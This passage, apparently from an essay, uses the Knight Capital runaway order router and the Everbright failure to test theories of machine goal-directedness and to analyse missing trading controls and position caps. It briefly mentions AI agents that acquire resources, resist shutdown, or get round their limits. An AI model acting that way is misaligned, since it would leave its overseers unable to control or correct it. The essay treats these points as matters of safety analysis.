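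Six systems, listed from least to most sophisticated, illustrate the disagreements. The first is a thermostat. The second is Power Peg as Knight used it until 2003, with a working share count, and the third is Power Peg as it ran in 2012, without one. The fourth is a router that compares the ways of filling an order and picks the cheapest. The fifth is a trading system built by reinforcement learning, in which a training program repeatedly runs the system and adjusts it towards behaviour that scores highly. The sixth is Knight as a company.

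### Predicting a machine by its supposed goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system really has beliefs and goals if people can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it does. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, explains that people predict the weather from the laws of physics and a computer from what its designers built it to do. With people and animals, they take what Dennett called the intentional stance, assuming that the creature has beliefs and goals and expecting it to do whatever would serve the goals if the beliefs were true. Dennett sometimes extended this even to a thermostat.

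The strategy works on the old Power Peg. Someone who supposed that it wanted to buy 500 shares would expect it to stop at 500, and it did. The same supposition fails for the 2012 version, because it predicts five purchases of 100 shares and the average order led to nearly 19,000 purchases. But after watching for a minute, an observer could suppose instead that the router wanted to buy as many shares as possible, and from then on every prediction would come true. By the standard of prediction alone, the faulty router still had a goal, though a stranger one.

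Bennett argues in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that we don't need to attribute a goal to a thermostat, because a single mechanism explains everything it does. Its switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70, which describes all its behaviour without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* contrasts the thermostat with an animal looking for food. The animal finds food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical process covers just those cases. In all of them, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it, so attributing a goal to it helps explain its behaviour.

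By Bennett's criterion, both versions of Power Peg were like a thermostat, because one loop accounts for everything each version did. The company was like an animal, because no single mechanism links what its people did in the days around the accident, but their actions all make sense as attempts to keep the firm in business. They switched off trading algorithms, searched logs, reversed a software update, sold billions of dollars of shares to a bank at a discount and raised $400 million from investors.

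### Why a utility function is too easy to find

Economists have a more mathematical definition. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. One could then say that a system pursues a goal if its behaviour maximises a utility function.

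Drexler points out that these conditions rule out little. They hold for an agent that never does anything, for one that values all outcomes equally, and for one that acts only once and so has no chance to contradict itself. The runaway router also meets them, because a program that never stops sending orders perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to each child order sent and 0 to everything else. So does a thermostat with a broken switch, if its utility function rewards leaving the heating on.

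Drexler uses the fact that almost any behaviour fits some utility function to show that a service can be formally rational without having far-reaching aims. Software does not automatically value rewards or pursue outcomes beyond its task, even if its choices are perfectly consistent. Since almost any behaviour fits some utility function, finding one for SMARS would be no evidence that the router was pursuing a goal. To test whether it was, an observer has to say beforehand which outcomes could count as goals.

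### Whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects

A third approach is to ask what a system would do if circumstances were different. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy, the rule linking what it observes to what it does, if its actions came to have different effects. One of its examples of an agent is a firm that sets a price to maximise profit, and would set a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. Its examples also include a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

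Kenton and colleagues also describe a mouse on a row of three squares with ice on the floor. The mouse starts in the middle. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, and the mouse ends up on the side it chose three times out of four, so it should go right. Suppose the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the opposite way. A mouse that had learned of the change would go left to end up on the right. Kenton and colleagues look for this kind of change, in which the mouse's rule changes because its actions have different effects.

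A thermostat fails the test because, if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that makes them.

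The old Power Peg fails for the same reason. Its rule was to keep sending orders until the total reached 500 shares, and that rule would have stayed the same if its orders had had different effects. If each order for 100 shares had obtained only 50, it would have sent ten orders instead of five, which looks like adaptation but follows from the same rule. If an exchange had begun treating its buy orders as sales, it would have kept sending buy orders. The 2012 version also fails, so the test does not distinguish the router that worked from the one that lost more than $400 million.

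The cheapest-route router is harder to classify. Suppose it needs 250 shares, which one exchange offers at $10.02 plus a fee of 0.3 cents a share, and a dark pool offers at $10.022 with no fee. The dark pool is a tenth of a cent cheaper per share. If the exchange dropped its fee, the router would switch to the exchange, but it would again be applying the same rule to a new list of fees. A more elaborate router might record how often each venue filled its orders and revise its estimates accordingly. It would change its behavior if its actions had different effects, so it seems to pass the test, though only in a very narrow domain. One could still object that the estimates are just more inputs to a fixed rule. Kenton and colleagues similarly concede that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the analyst includes in the model.

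Kenton and colleagues disagree with Drexler about reinforcement learning. They say that a system is generally not an agent once its developers stop training it. If a trained trading system's orders began to move prices twice as far as before, for example, it would trade by the old rule until somebody retrained it. They do count the training process as an agent. Drexler agrees that the trained system need not seek rewards, since rewards are signals that guide training, not things the trained system values. But he also denies that the training system seeks rewards, because it hands them out. The disagreement is partly over words. Kenton and colleagues ask only whether the rule would adapt, while Drexler has in mind an agent that wants its reward. A trading system that kept learning while it traded would pass their test, but it would not have to want rewards.

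Knight as a company meets the test for pursuing a goal, much as a firm that sets a price does, provided that it finds out what effects its actions are having. On 1 August its staff struggled to do this while the orders were still going out.

### Putting a number on goal pursuit

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat goal pursuit as a matter of degree and turn Dennett's idea into a score. They model how a system would behave if it pursued a possible goal with a given level of competence and were otherwise as random as possible. They then find the level of competence that best matches the system's actual behaviour. The score is how much better this model predicts the behaviour than chance does.

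For a repeated choice between two actions, with equal stakes each time, their formula reduces to

score = r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r) + ln 2,

where r is the proportion of choices that serve the goal and ln is the natural logarithm. In one of their examples a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The first two terms come to −0.50 and ln 2 is 0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest score possible, and one that moves at random scores 0.

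Power Peg fits this set-up if each pass through the loop counts as a choice between sending another child order and stopping, and the goal is to fill the customer's order exactly. The old version always chose correctly, but the 2012 version always sent another order, which was correct only until the customer's order was full. If a typical customer wanted about 1,900 shares, sending another order was correct for about 19 of the 18,900 executions, or one in a thousand.

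| Behaviour | Share of choices that serve the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Moving at random | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mouse that usually goes towards the cheese | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| Power Peg with its count | 1 | 0.69 |
| Power Peg without its count | 0.001 | 0.69 |

The faulty router scores the same as the working one to two decimal places. The score measures only how far behaviour is from chance, and getting nearly every choice wrong is as unlikely by chance as getting nearly every choice right. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest an adjusted version that gives negative scores to systems that do worse than chance. The faulty router would then score about −0.69, as if it were trying hard to make the wrong choices.

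The score also depends on when one measures it. While the first 19 child orders were going out, the two versions of Power Peg behaved identically and every choice was correct. MacDermott and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, which uses only the situations a system actually encounters. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the related worry that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as AI systems grow more capable, so it also examines what goes on inside them. Looking inside an old order router is much easier than looking inside a neural network, because a programmer can read the loop and see that the count is missing.

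Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such scores can ever be objective, partly because goals can be more or less specific. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and the same match may be evidence for either goal. Similarly, the runaway router succeeded every time if its goal was to obtain at least 500 shares, since the customers got their shares, but it failed every time if its goal was to obtain exactly 500. Nothing in the router's behaviour settles which description is right, so choosing between them requires knowing what Knight wanted.

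This seems right about measures based on behaviour alone. It is a less persuasive reason to give up on the question, because the working loop compared shares bought with shares ordered, and whether a program makes such a comparison does not depend on the observer.

### Where the accounts part company

This comparison omits the utility definition because all six systems meet it. The other accounts give conflicting answers, and the table also includes a simpler test, which is whether the system compares its results with a target.

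| System | Does talk of goals add anything to a description of the mechanism? | Would it change its policy if its actions had different effects? | Does it compare results with a target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes |
| Power Peg with its count | No | No | Yes |
| Power Peg without its count | No | No | No |
| Cheapest-route router | A little | Only if it learns from its own results | Yes, if it keeps a count |
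| Trading system built by reinforcement learning | Often | Only while training continues | Depends on what it can observe |
| Knight as a company | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Kenton and colleagues trace the idea behind the last column to cybernetics, a mid-twentieth-century field that studied control in machines and animals. They summarise its view of an agent as a system whose behaviour adapts to achieve an objective. They also cite Flint (2020), who defines an optimising system as a part of the world that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. The old Power Peg fits Flint's definition well, because the router would still end up trading the number of shares on the parent order if prices changed or shares vanished from a venue. The 2012 version had no such end point and moved further from the customer's order with every trade.

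Richard Ngo's definition, also on their list, is much more demanding. It requires a goal-directed system to have self-awareness, planning and flexibility, among other things. Neither version of Power Peg comes close to meeting it, and this is the sense of goal-directedness that matters in worries about an AI agent that acquires resources or resists shutdown. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a newer test for governing AI systems, proposed by Chiappetta and Mahari, which grades a system's purpose among other things. Its lowest level for purpose is "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive". Even that slightly overstates what the 2012 router could do, since after it started on an order it did not react to what it had already bought.

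Neither version of Knight's software therefore pursued a goal in the demanding sense, but in the thin sense used in cybernetics only the faulty version lacked one. Any argument that relies on the claim that the software pursued no goal should state which sense it uses, and the thin sense is more useful for explaining the accident.

### The missing count as lost feedback

In engineering, feedback means that the result of an action affects what happens next. A thermostat needs a target temperature, a sensor that measures the actual temperature, and a switch that responds to the difference. In Power Peg, the target was the size of the parent order, the sensor was the running total, and the switch was the check that ended the loop. The 2005 change disconnected the sensor but, according to the SEC's description of the code, left the rest in place.

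The router behaved like a thermostat whose sensor is stuck at 60 degrees. The owner sets it to 68, and the room warms to 68, then 80, then 95, while the thermostat still reads 60. The target is correct and the switch works, but the heating runs until the fuel is gone or somebody turns it off. The room overheats because the sensor is faulty, not because the thermostat has become too eager to heat it.

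A router that kept count of the shares it had traded would have stopped when the order was filled. In the classic stories about dangerous AI, such as Minsky's chess machine, a system causes more harm the better it pursues its goal. At Knight, the harm came because the router failed at the most basic part of pursuing a goal, checking whether the job was finished. Making the rest of the router more intelligent might not have helped. If it had been excellent at finding the cheapest shares but had no count, it would still have bought the wrong number of them.

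Accurate tracking would have stopped the router partly because the target was modest, at 500 shares. If the order had been to buy as many shares as possible, accurate tracking would have kept the router going. A limited target together with a working check on progress towards it would have protected Knight, but Power Peg had only the target. The firm did have the information, since another of its systems had already recorded the parent orders as complete.

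### Was the software single-minded?

Kampik, Amaral and Hübner (2021), in *Developer Operations and Engineering Multi-Agent Systems*, come close to this diagnosis. They work on building software from interacting agents, which are programs with their own goals and beliefs. They observe that software engineers usually attribute the Knight accident to poor testing and quality control. They propose another root cause, the "single-mindedness and lack of meaningful goal-orientation" of the component that kept issuing orders without reassessing whether this served the trading system's overall objectives.

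The two halves of that phrase seem to conflict, since a single-minded person is too devoted to a goal. They fit together if single-mindedness means continuing an activity without regard to its purpose, and this is a fair description of the runaway loop. But it does not explain the failure, because the seven servers that had the new code did not assess Knight's overall objectives either, and they handled their orders correctly. Power Peg had not assessed those objectives either in the years when Knight relied on it. By 2012, though, the loop was no longer linked to the number of shares it had bought. Restoring that link would have ended every loop without giving the router any information about Knight's objectives.

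A router that took account of Knight's total position might have been a useful second line of defence, since it could have stopped long before the firm was in danger, even with its count of filled shares broken. But a fixed ceiling on the position would do the same without an agent.

The remedies that Kampik and colleagues suggest would have had mixed results at Knight. One is to test whether a software agent's reasoning leads from its goals and beliefs to the expected actions. Such a test of Power Peg in 2005 would have exposed the fault, but so would an ordinary test that the function stopped at the right quantity. Another is a gradual launch, in which new software first observes live conditions without being able to act on them. This would have tested Knight's new code, but the trouble came from a server that did not have it. Kampik and colleagues acknowledge that the tools for building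 agents that reason from goals and beliefs are not yet ready for industry.

### Whose goal it was

One might answer that the router obviously had a goal because the people who wrote it did. Knight built SMARS to fill its customers' orders, and that goal belonged to the firm or its programmers. Kenton and colleagues give a principled version of this reply when they count a thermostat and the process that created it together as an agent.

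The reply works for the old Power Peg, because somebody at Knight chose its rule with the outcome in mind. If child orders had behaved differently, the programmers would have written the function differently. The reply fails for the 2012 version. The endless loop was a side effect of moving the count for another application, and nobody designed it for its effects. The people who made that change were not considering the consequences of Power Peg's child orders, so they would very probably have made the same change even if those consequences had been quite different. The faulty router therefore fails the test of *Discovering Agents* even when its creation process is included, whereas the working router passes on those terms.

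The reply is partly right. If "the system" means the whole of Knight, including its technicians and traders, then it was pursuing goals throughout the accident, though the component that sent the orders was not. The component is what matters for the narrower question of what a bounded service can do when it fails, because developers rely on such services to run unattended. A later section discusses how responsibility divides between the software and the firm.

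### Whether "goalless" explains anything

A sharper objection is that almost all software, including spreadsheets and the programs that run washing machines, lacks goals in any serious sense. The lack of a goal therefore cannot explain why this program failed and lost $440 million in one morning.

The objection is correct, and it defeats any account on which Knight lost its money because the router had no goals. An explanation has to point to a difference, and the relevant differences here are between the version of Power Peg with a count and the version without, and between the eighth server and the other seven. None of these versions or servers had a goal in the demanding sense of the word.

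The claim that the router pursued no goal still rules out explanations of the trading that rely on a motive or plan. It also makes the accident a counterexample to the view that only systems with aims can cause serious harm. One case shows that such harm is possible without aims, but not how common it is.

The objection fails for the thin sense of pursuing a goal, because plenty of ordinary software compares its results with a target. A program that copies a file often checks that the copy matches the original, and a lift checks which floor it has reached. Losing such a check is a fault in a particular machine, so it can explain why one loop kept running when others ended.

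### Behaviour that looks aimed

The runaway router looked purposeful to people outside the firm. Nanex saw a program repeatedly buying high and selling low, and concluded that somebody had written it to do so. Drexler calls apparent striving of this kind "tropism", though he applies the word to something larger. He borrows it from biology, where it describes movements such as a plant growing towards light without wanting anything.

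Drexler's tropisms are tendencies of whole collections of services. Bostrom expected a powerful agent to have subgoals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, and Drexler argues that a world of bounded services would tend towards them too, without any agent planning it. People keep useful software in service, and systems that provide valuable services attract more resources. Security services protect the integrity of other programs because customers want reliable software. The result can resemble a will to survive and grow, but in Drexler's view, treating it as one would be much like attributing a will to an ecosystem or an economy. Doing so may be helpful, but it does not make the economy an agent.

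Some features of the Knight case resemble these tendencies, but differ in a way that Drexler's account does not cover. Power Peg survived on Knight's servers for nine years after its last use because, according to insiders, it was awkward to remove. Drexler describes programs that persist because they are useful, but Power Peg had no use. SMARS also built up $6.65 billion in positions in 45 minutes, which looks like the acquisition of resources, but the positions served no further end and Knight took a heavy loss to get rid of them.

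The market on the other side of Knight's trades was the better example of a tropism that morning. Other firms' traders and programs detected a buyer that kept raising its price and sold to it, each firm for its own profit. Through separate and mostly ordinary trades, they took hundreds of millions of dollars from Knight in less than an hour, much as a skilled opponent who had discovered the fault would have done. They did not need to know about the fault or coordinate with each other.

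## Which limits the router had and which it lacked

Drexler's definition of a bounded task covers limits on scope and duration, and in ordinary software projects also on resources and side effects. A system can have some of these limits without the others.

It also matters where a limit is. Some limits exist only in the designers' intentions, some are in the system's own code, and some are in a separate check that keeps working when that code fails. The table applies this distinction to Power Peg, the part of SMARS that ran out of control.

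| Kind of limit | What Knight intended | What the code enforced in 2012 | What an outside check enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the task | Fill customers' parent orders | It acted only on parent orders | Several checks on parent orders before they reached SMARS |
| Permitted actions | Buy or sell the stock the customer named, within the law | It could only send share orders | A price cap that did not cover these orders |
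| Number and rate of actions | As many child orders as the parent order needed | Nothing | Nothing |
| Resources at stake | The value of the customer's order | Nothing | Nothing, though one account had a $2 million limit on paper |
| Duration | Until the order was full | Nothing | Nothing automatic |
| Effects on the world | Small trades that barely move a price | Nothing | Trading halts in single stocks, imposed by the exchanges |

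Three of the empty cells in the third column have the same cause. When Power Peg still kept a running total of the shares it had bought, an order for 500 shares at $20 limited it to five purchases of 100 shares, $10,000 and about a second of trading. That total capped the number of actions, the money spent and the time. The 2005 change removed all three caps but left the scope of the task as it was, so anyone at Knight could still have said in 2012 that SMARS only filled customers' orders.

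### The checks around the router

Knight checked orders mainly before they reached SMARS. The SEC found controls against erroneous orders in the customer interface, the order management system and the system that filled customers' orders inside the firm. Such controls catch errors like an extra zero in a customer's order. The 212 orders contained no mistake, and the failure began after they had passed the last of these checks.

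Knight had no adequate check on the orders leaving SMARS. It did not compare them with the orders that had entered the router, and it had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. Checking child orders one at a time would not have helped much, because only their number was wrong. An order for 100 shares at $20 is worth $2,000, and almost any limit on the size of a single order would let it through.

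Knight capped the prices of the orders SMARS sent out. For a parent order to buy, the cap was 9.5 percent above the lowest offer in the country when the order arrived, so with an offer of $10.02 the router could have paid up to about $10.97. For a sale, the limit was 9.5 percent below the best bid. But the cap did not apply to orders that Knight received before the market opened and that were meant for the opening auction, which included the 212 orders. Even without this gap, the cap would have blocked orders only in stocks whose prices moved more than 9.5 percent. The SEC counted 37 stocks that moved more than 10 percent while Knight did most of the trading, so the cap would probably have stopped nothing in most of the 154 stocks.

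The law on short selling was another limit on permitted actions. Knight sold shares it had not arranged to borrow, and it marked its accidental short sales as long, although brokers must mark them as short. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) had listed borrowing and marking among the duties that a broker must check before sending each order. An automatic check of these duties could have blocked much of the selling that left Knight $3.15 billion short, but not the buying.

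The most telling control was a $2 million limit on the gross position in Knight's 33 Account, meaning its long and short positions added together. The account temporarily held several kinds of position, including shares that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order. The runaway purchases and sales ended up there because the customers' orders were already filled, so a growing balance was a good sign that the firm was trading shares nobody had asked for. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. If all the unwanted shares went into the account, it finished the morning at more than 3,000 times its limit. Since the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

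Senior staff saw the balance growing at the opening on PMON, Knight's main tool for monitoring risk, which showed positions after the trades had happened. PMON could not block orders and sent no automatic alerts. It did not display the limits, so a person looking at the 33 Account had to know already that the ceiling was $2 million. On busy mornings it also ran late and gave inaccurate figures. Outside the firm, Nanex's software raised alarms for hundreds of stocks, starting at the opening bell, according to *Nanex* (2012).

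Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders that were already on their way to the market. The firm had no overall capital threshold, a preset ceiling on its total exposure, that could block orders automatically. Knight was able to build automatic stops, since the SEC mentions in a footnote that certain strategies of one trading group shut down by themselves when they passed their profit-and-loss limits. The SEC does not explain why the router had nothing similar. A likely reason is that a trading strategy puts the firm's money at risk every day, while a router for customers' orders ties up hardly any when it works properly.

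That left Knight's employees to stop the router, and they had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The New York Stock Exchange called them within minutes of the opening, but a former high-speed trader told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a minute or two was "an eternity" on these time scales.

The exchanges supplied the only automatic limit that worked. The law firm CMS (2012) quotes Schapiro, then head of the SEC, on the circuit breakers that halted trading in individual stocks whose prices swung too far. These breakers don't protect the firm doing the trading, so Knight could build up a ruinous position in 154 stocks without tripping a breaker in most of them.

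### What the law already required

Knight broke Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which addresses this gap. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) applies to any broker or dealer with direct access to an exchange or similar trading venue. Such a firm must have financial controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also be reasonably designed to reject erroneous orders, meaning orders with an unreasonable price or size, judged singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The firm must keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

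When it adopted the rule, the SEC insisted that the controls be automatic and act before an order reached the market. It also wanted firms to measure their exposure by the orders they had entered rather than the trades they had completed, because a fast system can run up a large exposure before the reports of its trades come back. Some brokers asked to count only completed trades, since many trading strategies place far more orders than they expect to fill. The SEC let firms discount unfilled orders if a reasonable model supported the discount.

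In November 2010, 21 months before the accident, the SEC illustrated the danger with a case much like Knight's. If a faulty algorithm sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody noticed for two minutes, it would enter 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The rule was in force on 1 August 2012. Most of it had applied since 14 July 2011. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2011) postponed the part that mattered most, the capital threshold, until 30 November 2011, after industry groups explained that many brokers had no such controls and that building them was complicated. Knight had therefore been under that duty for eight months. Stock and options exchanges had already begun to enforce the rule. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to its clients, lists a Nasdaq settlement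 with the broker Jefferies from December 2011.

Knight's compliance department had assessed the firm's controls before the first deadline and concluded that they satisfied the rule. It mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. It did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or notice that PMON could not stop an order. Daniel Hawke of the SEC's enforcement division said in the SEC press release that brokers must ask of every component "what would happen if the component malfunctions". An inventory of existing controls cannot answer this because it does not show where a control is missing.

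Knight had also had a warning in October 2011. It used artificial data for a weekend test of its disaster recovery, and on Monday morning one of its market-making desks was still using that data to produce live price quotes. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then restricted the quoting system to market hours, added an item to a checklist, and made the system stop quoting after a single completed trade. That last change strictly limited the number of actions, but Knight applied it only to the system that had just failed.

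Some other firms also had weak controls. In November 2010 the FIA Principal Traders Group, made up of trading firms within the futures industry's trade body, published *Recommendations for Risk Controls for Trading Firms*. The group recommended ceilings on positions and order sizes, a limit on messages per second and a "kill button", and wanted firms to enforce such limits in several independent parts of a trading system. The advice was voluntary and meant mainly for firms with a direct connection to an exchange, such as Knight. Two months after the accident, Carol Clark of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago cited Knight's loss in *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) and argued for controls at every stage of a trade. The TRADE's *Fed fears increase in runaway algos* quotes her finding that most of the interviewed firms that built their own systems applied fewer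 checks to some strategies. The article links weak controls to competition among brokers to offer the fastest access to the market.

### How soon an enforced limit would have stopped the router

Knight's positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. If the $2 million limit on the 33 Account had blocked further orders automatically, it would have done so after about 0.8 seconds at that pace.

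The pace was not even, however. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues compared trading on the New York Stock Exchange with the average of the previous seven days. Volume was 12 percent above average in the first minute and 116 percent above it in the third. It peaked at 9:58, at about six times the usual level, then fell sharply and was close to normal by 10:15. (This may be why accounts give both 9:58 and 10:15 as the end of the trading.)

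A rough correction assumes that Knight's positions grew in step with the extra volume, that normal volume was the same every minute, and that the extra volume rose steadily to the peak and fell steadily to nothing by 10:15. The first minute then contributes only about a tenth of a percent of the total, or $6.6 million, and the account reaches $2 million after 18 seconds. Trading is normally heaviest at the opening, so 12 percent of the first minute's volume was probably more than this estimate assumes, and the true time was probably somewhat shorter.

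Knight could not sensibly have applied a $2 million ceiling to the whole firm. Its market makers traded $19.5 billion of shares a day, more than $800,000 a second, and would have reached that ceiling on an ordinary morning. The table therefore includes higher thresholds. The last column estimates losses at 7 percent of the position, the share Knight eventually lost. That rate is probably too high for small positions, because the router would have had less time to move prices.

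| Enforced limit on the unwanted position | Time to reach it at an even pace | Time to reach it after a slow start | Loss at 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | 18 seconds | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | 3 minutes | $7 million |
| $365 million (Knight's cash) | 2.5 minutes | 6 minutes | $26 million |
| $1 billion | 7 minutes | 12 minutes | $70 million |

Even the $1 billion ceiling, far too high for a firm with $365 million in cash, would have prevented about 85 percent of the loss. The rule did not set a figure. SEC staff explained in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker chooses its own threshold but should be able to show why it chose that amount and how the amount meaningfully limits the firm's exposure.

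The estimates assume that the blocking system had an up-to-date position at every moment, but PMON lagged when volume was high. At the average pace, each second of delay would have added $2.5 million to the position, and a minute about $150 million. The estimates also assume that the account was nearly empty at 9:30. If ordinary business had already filled it, the limit would have tripped sooner, but it would also have tripped on days when nothing was wrong, and staff might have raised it or switched it off.

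Knight's limit counted gross positions. A net limit, which subtracts short positions from long ones, would have measured only the $350 million difference between the two sides, which grew at about $130,000 a second. At an even pace, that difference would have taken 15 seconds to reach $2 million, and if the two sides had matched, the limit would never have tripped. Trading within one stock can also escape a position limit. The International Business Times reported buying high and selling low in Exelon, which loses money on each pair of trades while the position stays near zero, so only a limit on losses or on the number of trades would catch it.

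Finally, the check has to be somewhere the fault cannot affect it. If Knight had written the limit into the new SMARS code, the server that missed the update would also have lacked the limit, and the rollback would have removed it from the other seven.

### A check on shares sent against shares ordered

The SEC's example of a control, which compares the orders entering SMARS with the orders leaving it, would have acted even sooner. It needs no estimate of how much the firm can afford to lose. For a parent order of 500 shares in lots of 100, it would let five child orders through and block the sixth. At the average rate of seven executions a second for each parent order, it would have blocked the sixth in under a second.

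The comparison is difficult in practice because a router often sends orders for more shares than the customer ordered. This happens when some child orders arrive after the shares have gone. In the earlier example of a parent order for 1,000 shares, the router sent child orders for 400, 350 and 250, but the second obtained only 100. It then had to send another order for 250, bringing the total sent to 1,250. A check that added up everything sent would have blocked this correct order. The check has to add the shares already bought to those in orders that are still open, which means following reports from every venue.

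Knight could instead have set the check to stop the router at twice the size of each parent order. If a typical order was for about 1,900 shares, the 212 orders would then have left Knight with about 400,000 unwanted shares. At $20 each, these would have been worth about $8 million, and a 7 percent loss on them would have been about $560,000.

Such a check also has to keep its own count. Power Peg already compared shares bought with shares ordered, and it failed because its count had stopped updating. A second comparison that used the same count would have failed too. Knight had an independent source in the part of its order-handling system that had recorded the parent orders as complete.

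A cruder control would have needed no information about the customer's order. The FIA group's recommendations included a "repeated automated execution throttle", which counts how often a system trades and then re-enters the market without human intervention, and disables it after a set number until a person turns it back on. If Knight had set the number at 100 for each parent order, the loops would have ended after about 14 seconds, with roughly 2 million shares traded instead of 397 million. In a later survey described by Markets Media, every firm in the group that replied said it used such a throttle. FIA (2024) still includes the measure in its guidance.

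These controls guard against different faults. Comparing shares sent with shares ordered would have prevented nearly all of Knight's loss on 1 August, but it would have done nothing in October 2011, because the faulty price quotes did not come from a customer's order. A capital threshold would have allowed some losses on both occasions, but it works whatever the cause, even an unforeseen one. The SEC required firms to have both kinds of control.

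### Narrow tasks and capped effects

People who called SMARS a limited system were describing its task, which was to split up customers' orders and send them to trading venues. A narrow task doesn't limit the harm a system can do when it fails. That harm depends on what would stop the system and how soon. Power Peg would have kept running until someone at Knight stopped it, an outsider cut off the firm, or the market closed.

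An actor with broad aims can also have capped effects, the reverse of Knight's router, which had a narrow task but no cap on its effects. A reckless day trader with $10,000 in an account that allows neither borrowing nor short selling may try any strategy in any stock and can lose at most $10,000. The cap works as long as the trader cannot get round it. This condition is easy to meet with an order router, which does not look for ways round its limits, and much harder to meet with a capable agent that does.

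A cap on a firm's positions also may not protect other investors. A router that put $2 million into a single small company, as could have happened with Wizzard Software that morning, would stay within the 33 Account's limit but might still multiply the share price. Knight would lose little, and investors who bought at the top would bear much of the cost. Protecting them requires a limit on price or on the router's share of trading in one stock, which is why the exchanges' circuit breakers are a separate safeguard from a broker's capital threshold.

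A defender of bounded services can fairly reply that SMARS was not one. Drexler's account of bounded tasks includes limits on resources and side effects, and a later section examines the ways he proposes to constrain services. By that standard, the router had a bounded task in 2012 but was not a bounded system, so its failure does not show that properly bounded services are dangerous. This reply implies, however, that whether a service is bounded depends on facts its task description leaves out, such as whether anybody has connected a $2 million limit to the code that sends the orders.

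## Similar trading failures and the limits imposed since

Knight's accident was unusually costly, but other firms have had similar ones. In August 2013, faults in trading software hit Everbright Securities in Shanghai and Goldman Sachs in New York within four days of each other. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London typed a number into the wrong field and entered an order to sell $444 billion of shares. Each firm lost between $30 million and $50 million, and none needed a rescue.

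### Everbright and the missing feedback

On the morning of 16 August 2013, Shanghai's main stock index rose 5.96 percent in about two minutes. The buying came from a new program at Everbright, then China's fifth-largest brokerage by market value. *A Dishonest Mistake* (Zhou, 2013) reports that, according to Everbright's president, the program placed an order for 80 million yuan (about $13 million) at 11:02 a.m., did not receive the usual feedback, and then "made repetitive orders".

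This looks much like the fault at Knight. Power Peg had lost its count of shares traded, Everbright's program apparently got no report on its own orders, and both kept trading. The president's account may be self-serving, since he gave it two days after the accident and later resigned over it, but it is consistent with the regulator's. The China Securities Regulatory Commission blamed "program call errors and quota control failure" in a statement quoted in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*. "Quota control failure" suggests that the program had a limit on its own orders, which also failed.

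The program sent buy orders worth 23.4 billion yuan ($3.8 billion), nearly 300 times its original order. Orders worth 7.27 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) went through, at about $600 million a minute, four times Knight's average pace.

More than two thirds of the orders by value did not trade, probably because of the exchange's ordinary rules. According to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16*, each order could buy only the shares on offer at the five best prices, and any remainder lapsed. The exchange also forbids trades at more than 10 percent above a stock's last closing price, and Zhou reports that almost all the large companies' shares hit that limit.

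The exchange's monitoring system raised dozens of alerts between 11:05 and 11:07, and its staff phoned Everbright at 11:07, when the burst of orders was already ending. Some of the managers they reached were out of the office, and others did not know enough to help. Everbright's own staff, not the exchange, stopped the program by cutting the power, according to Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013).

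An automatic block at the exchange would have been hard to design, because all the orders complied with the trading rules and a broker's own orders arrived through the same channel as its customers' orders. The exchange pointed out that 7 billion yuan of purchases by Everbright looked much the same as 100,000 customers spending 70,000 yuan each.

Everbright itself was much better placed to catch the error. It had begun designing the program only in June and had used it for fewer than 15 trading days (Chen, 2013, *Error costs Everbright millions*). The department that ran it had never been part of the firm's internal risk control system.

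With no explanation for the orders, rumours spread, including one of good news for banks. Han, Cui and Meng, in *The Chinese Stock Markets on Trial*, concluded that the market was deep enough to absorb the orders and recovered well, but that prices swung widely afterwards because traders were poor at working out what the orders meant.

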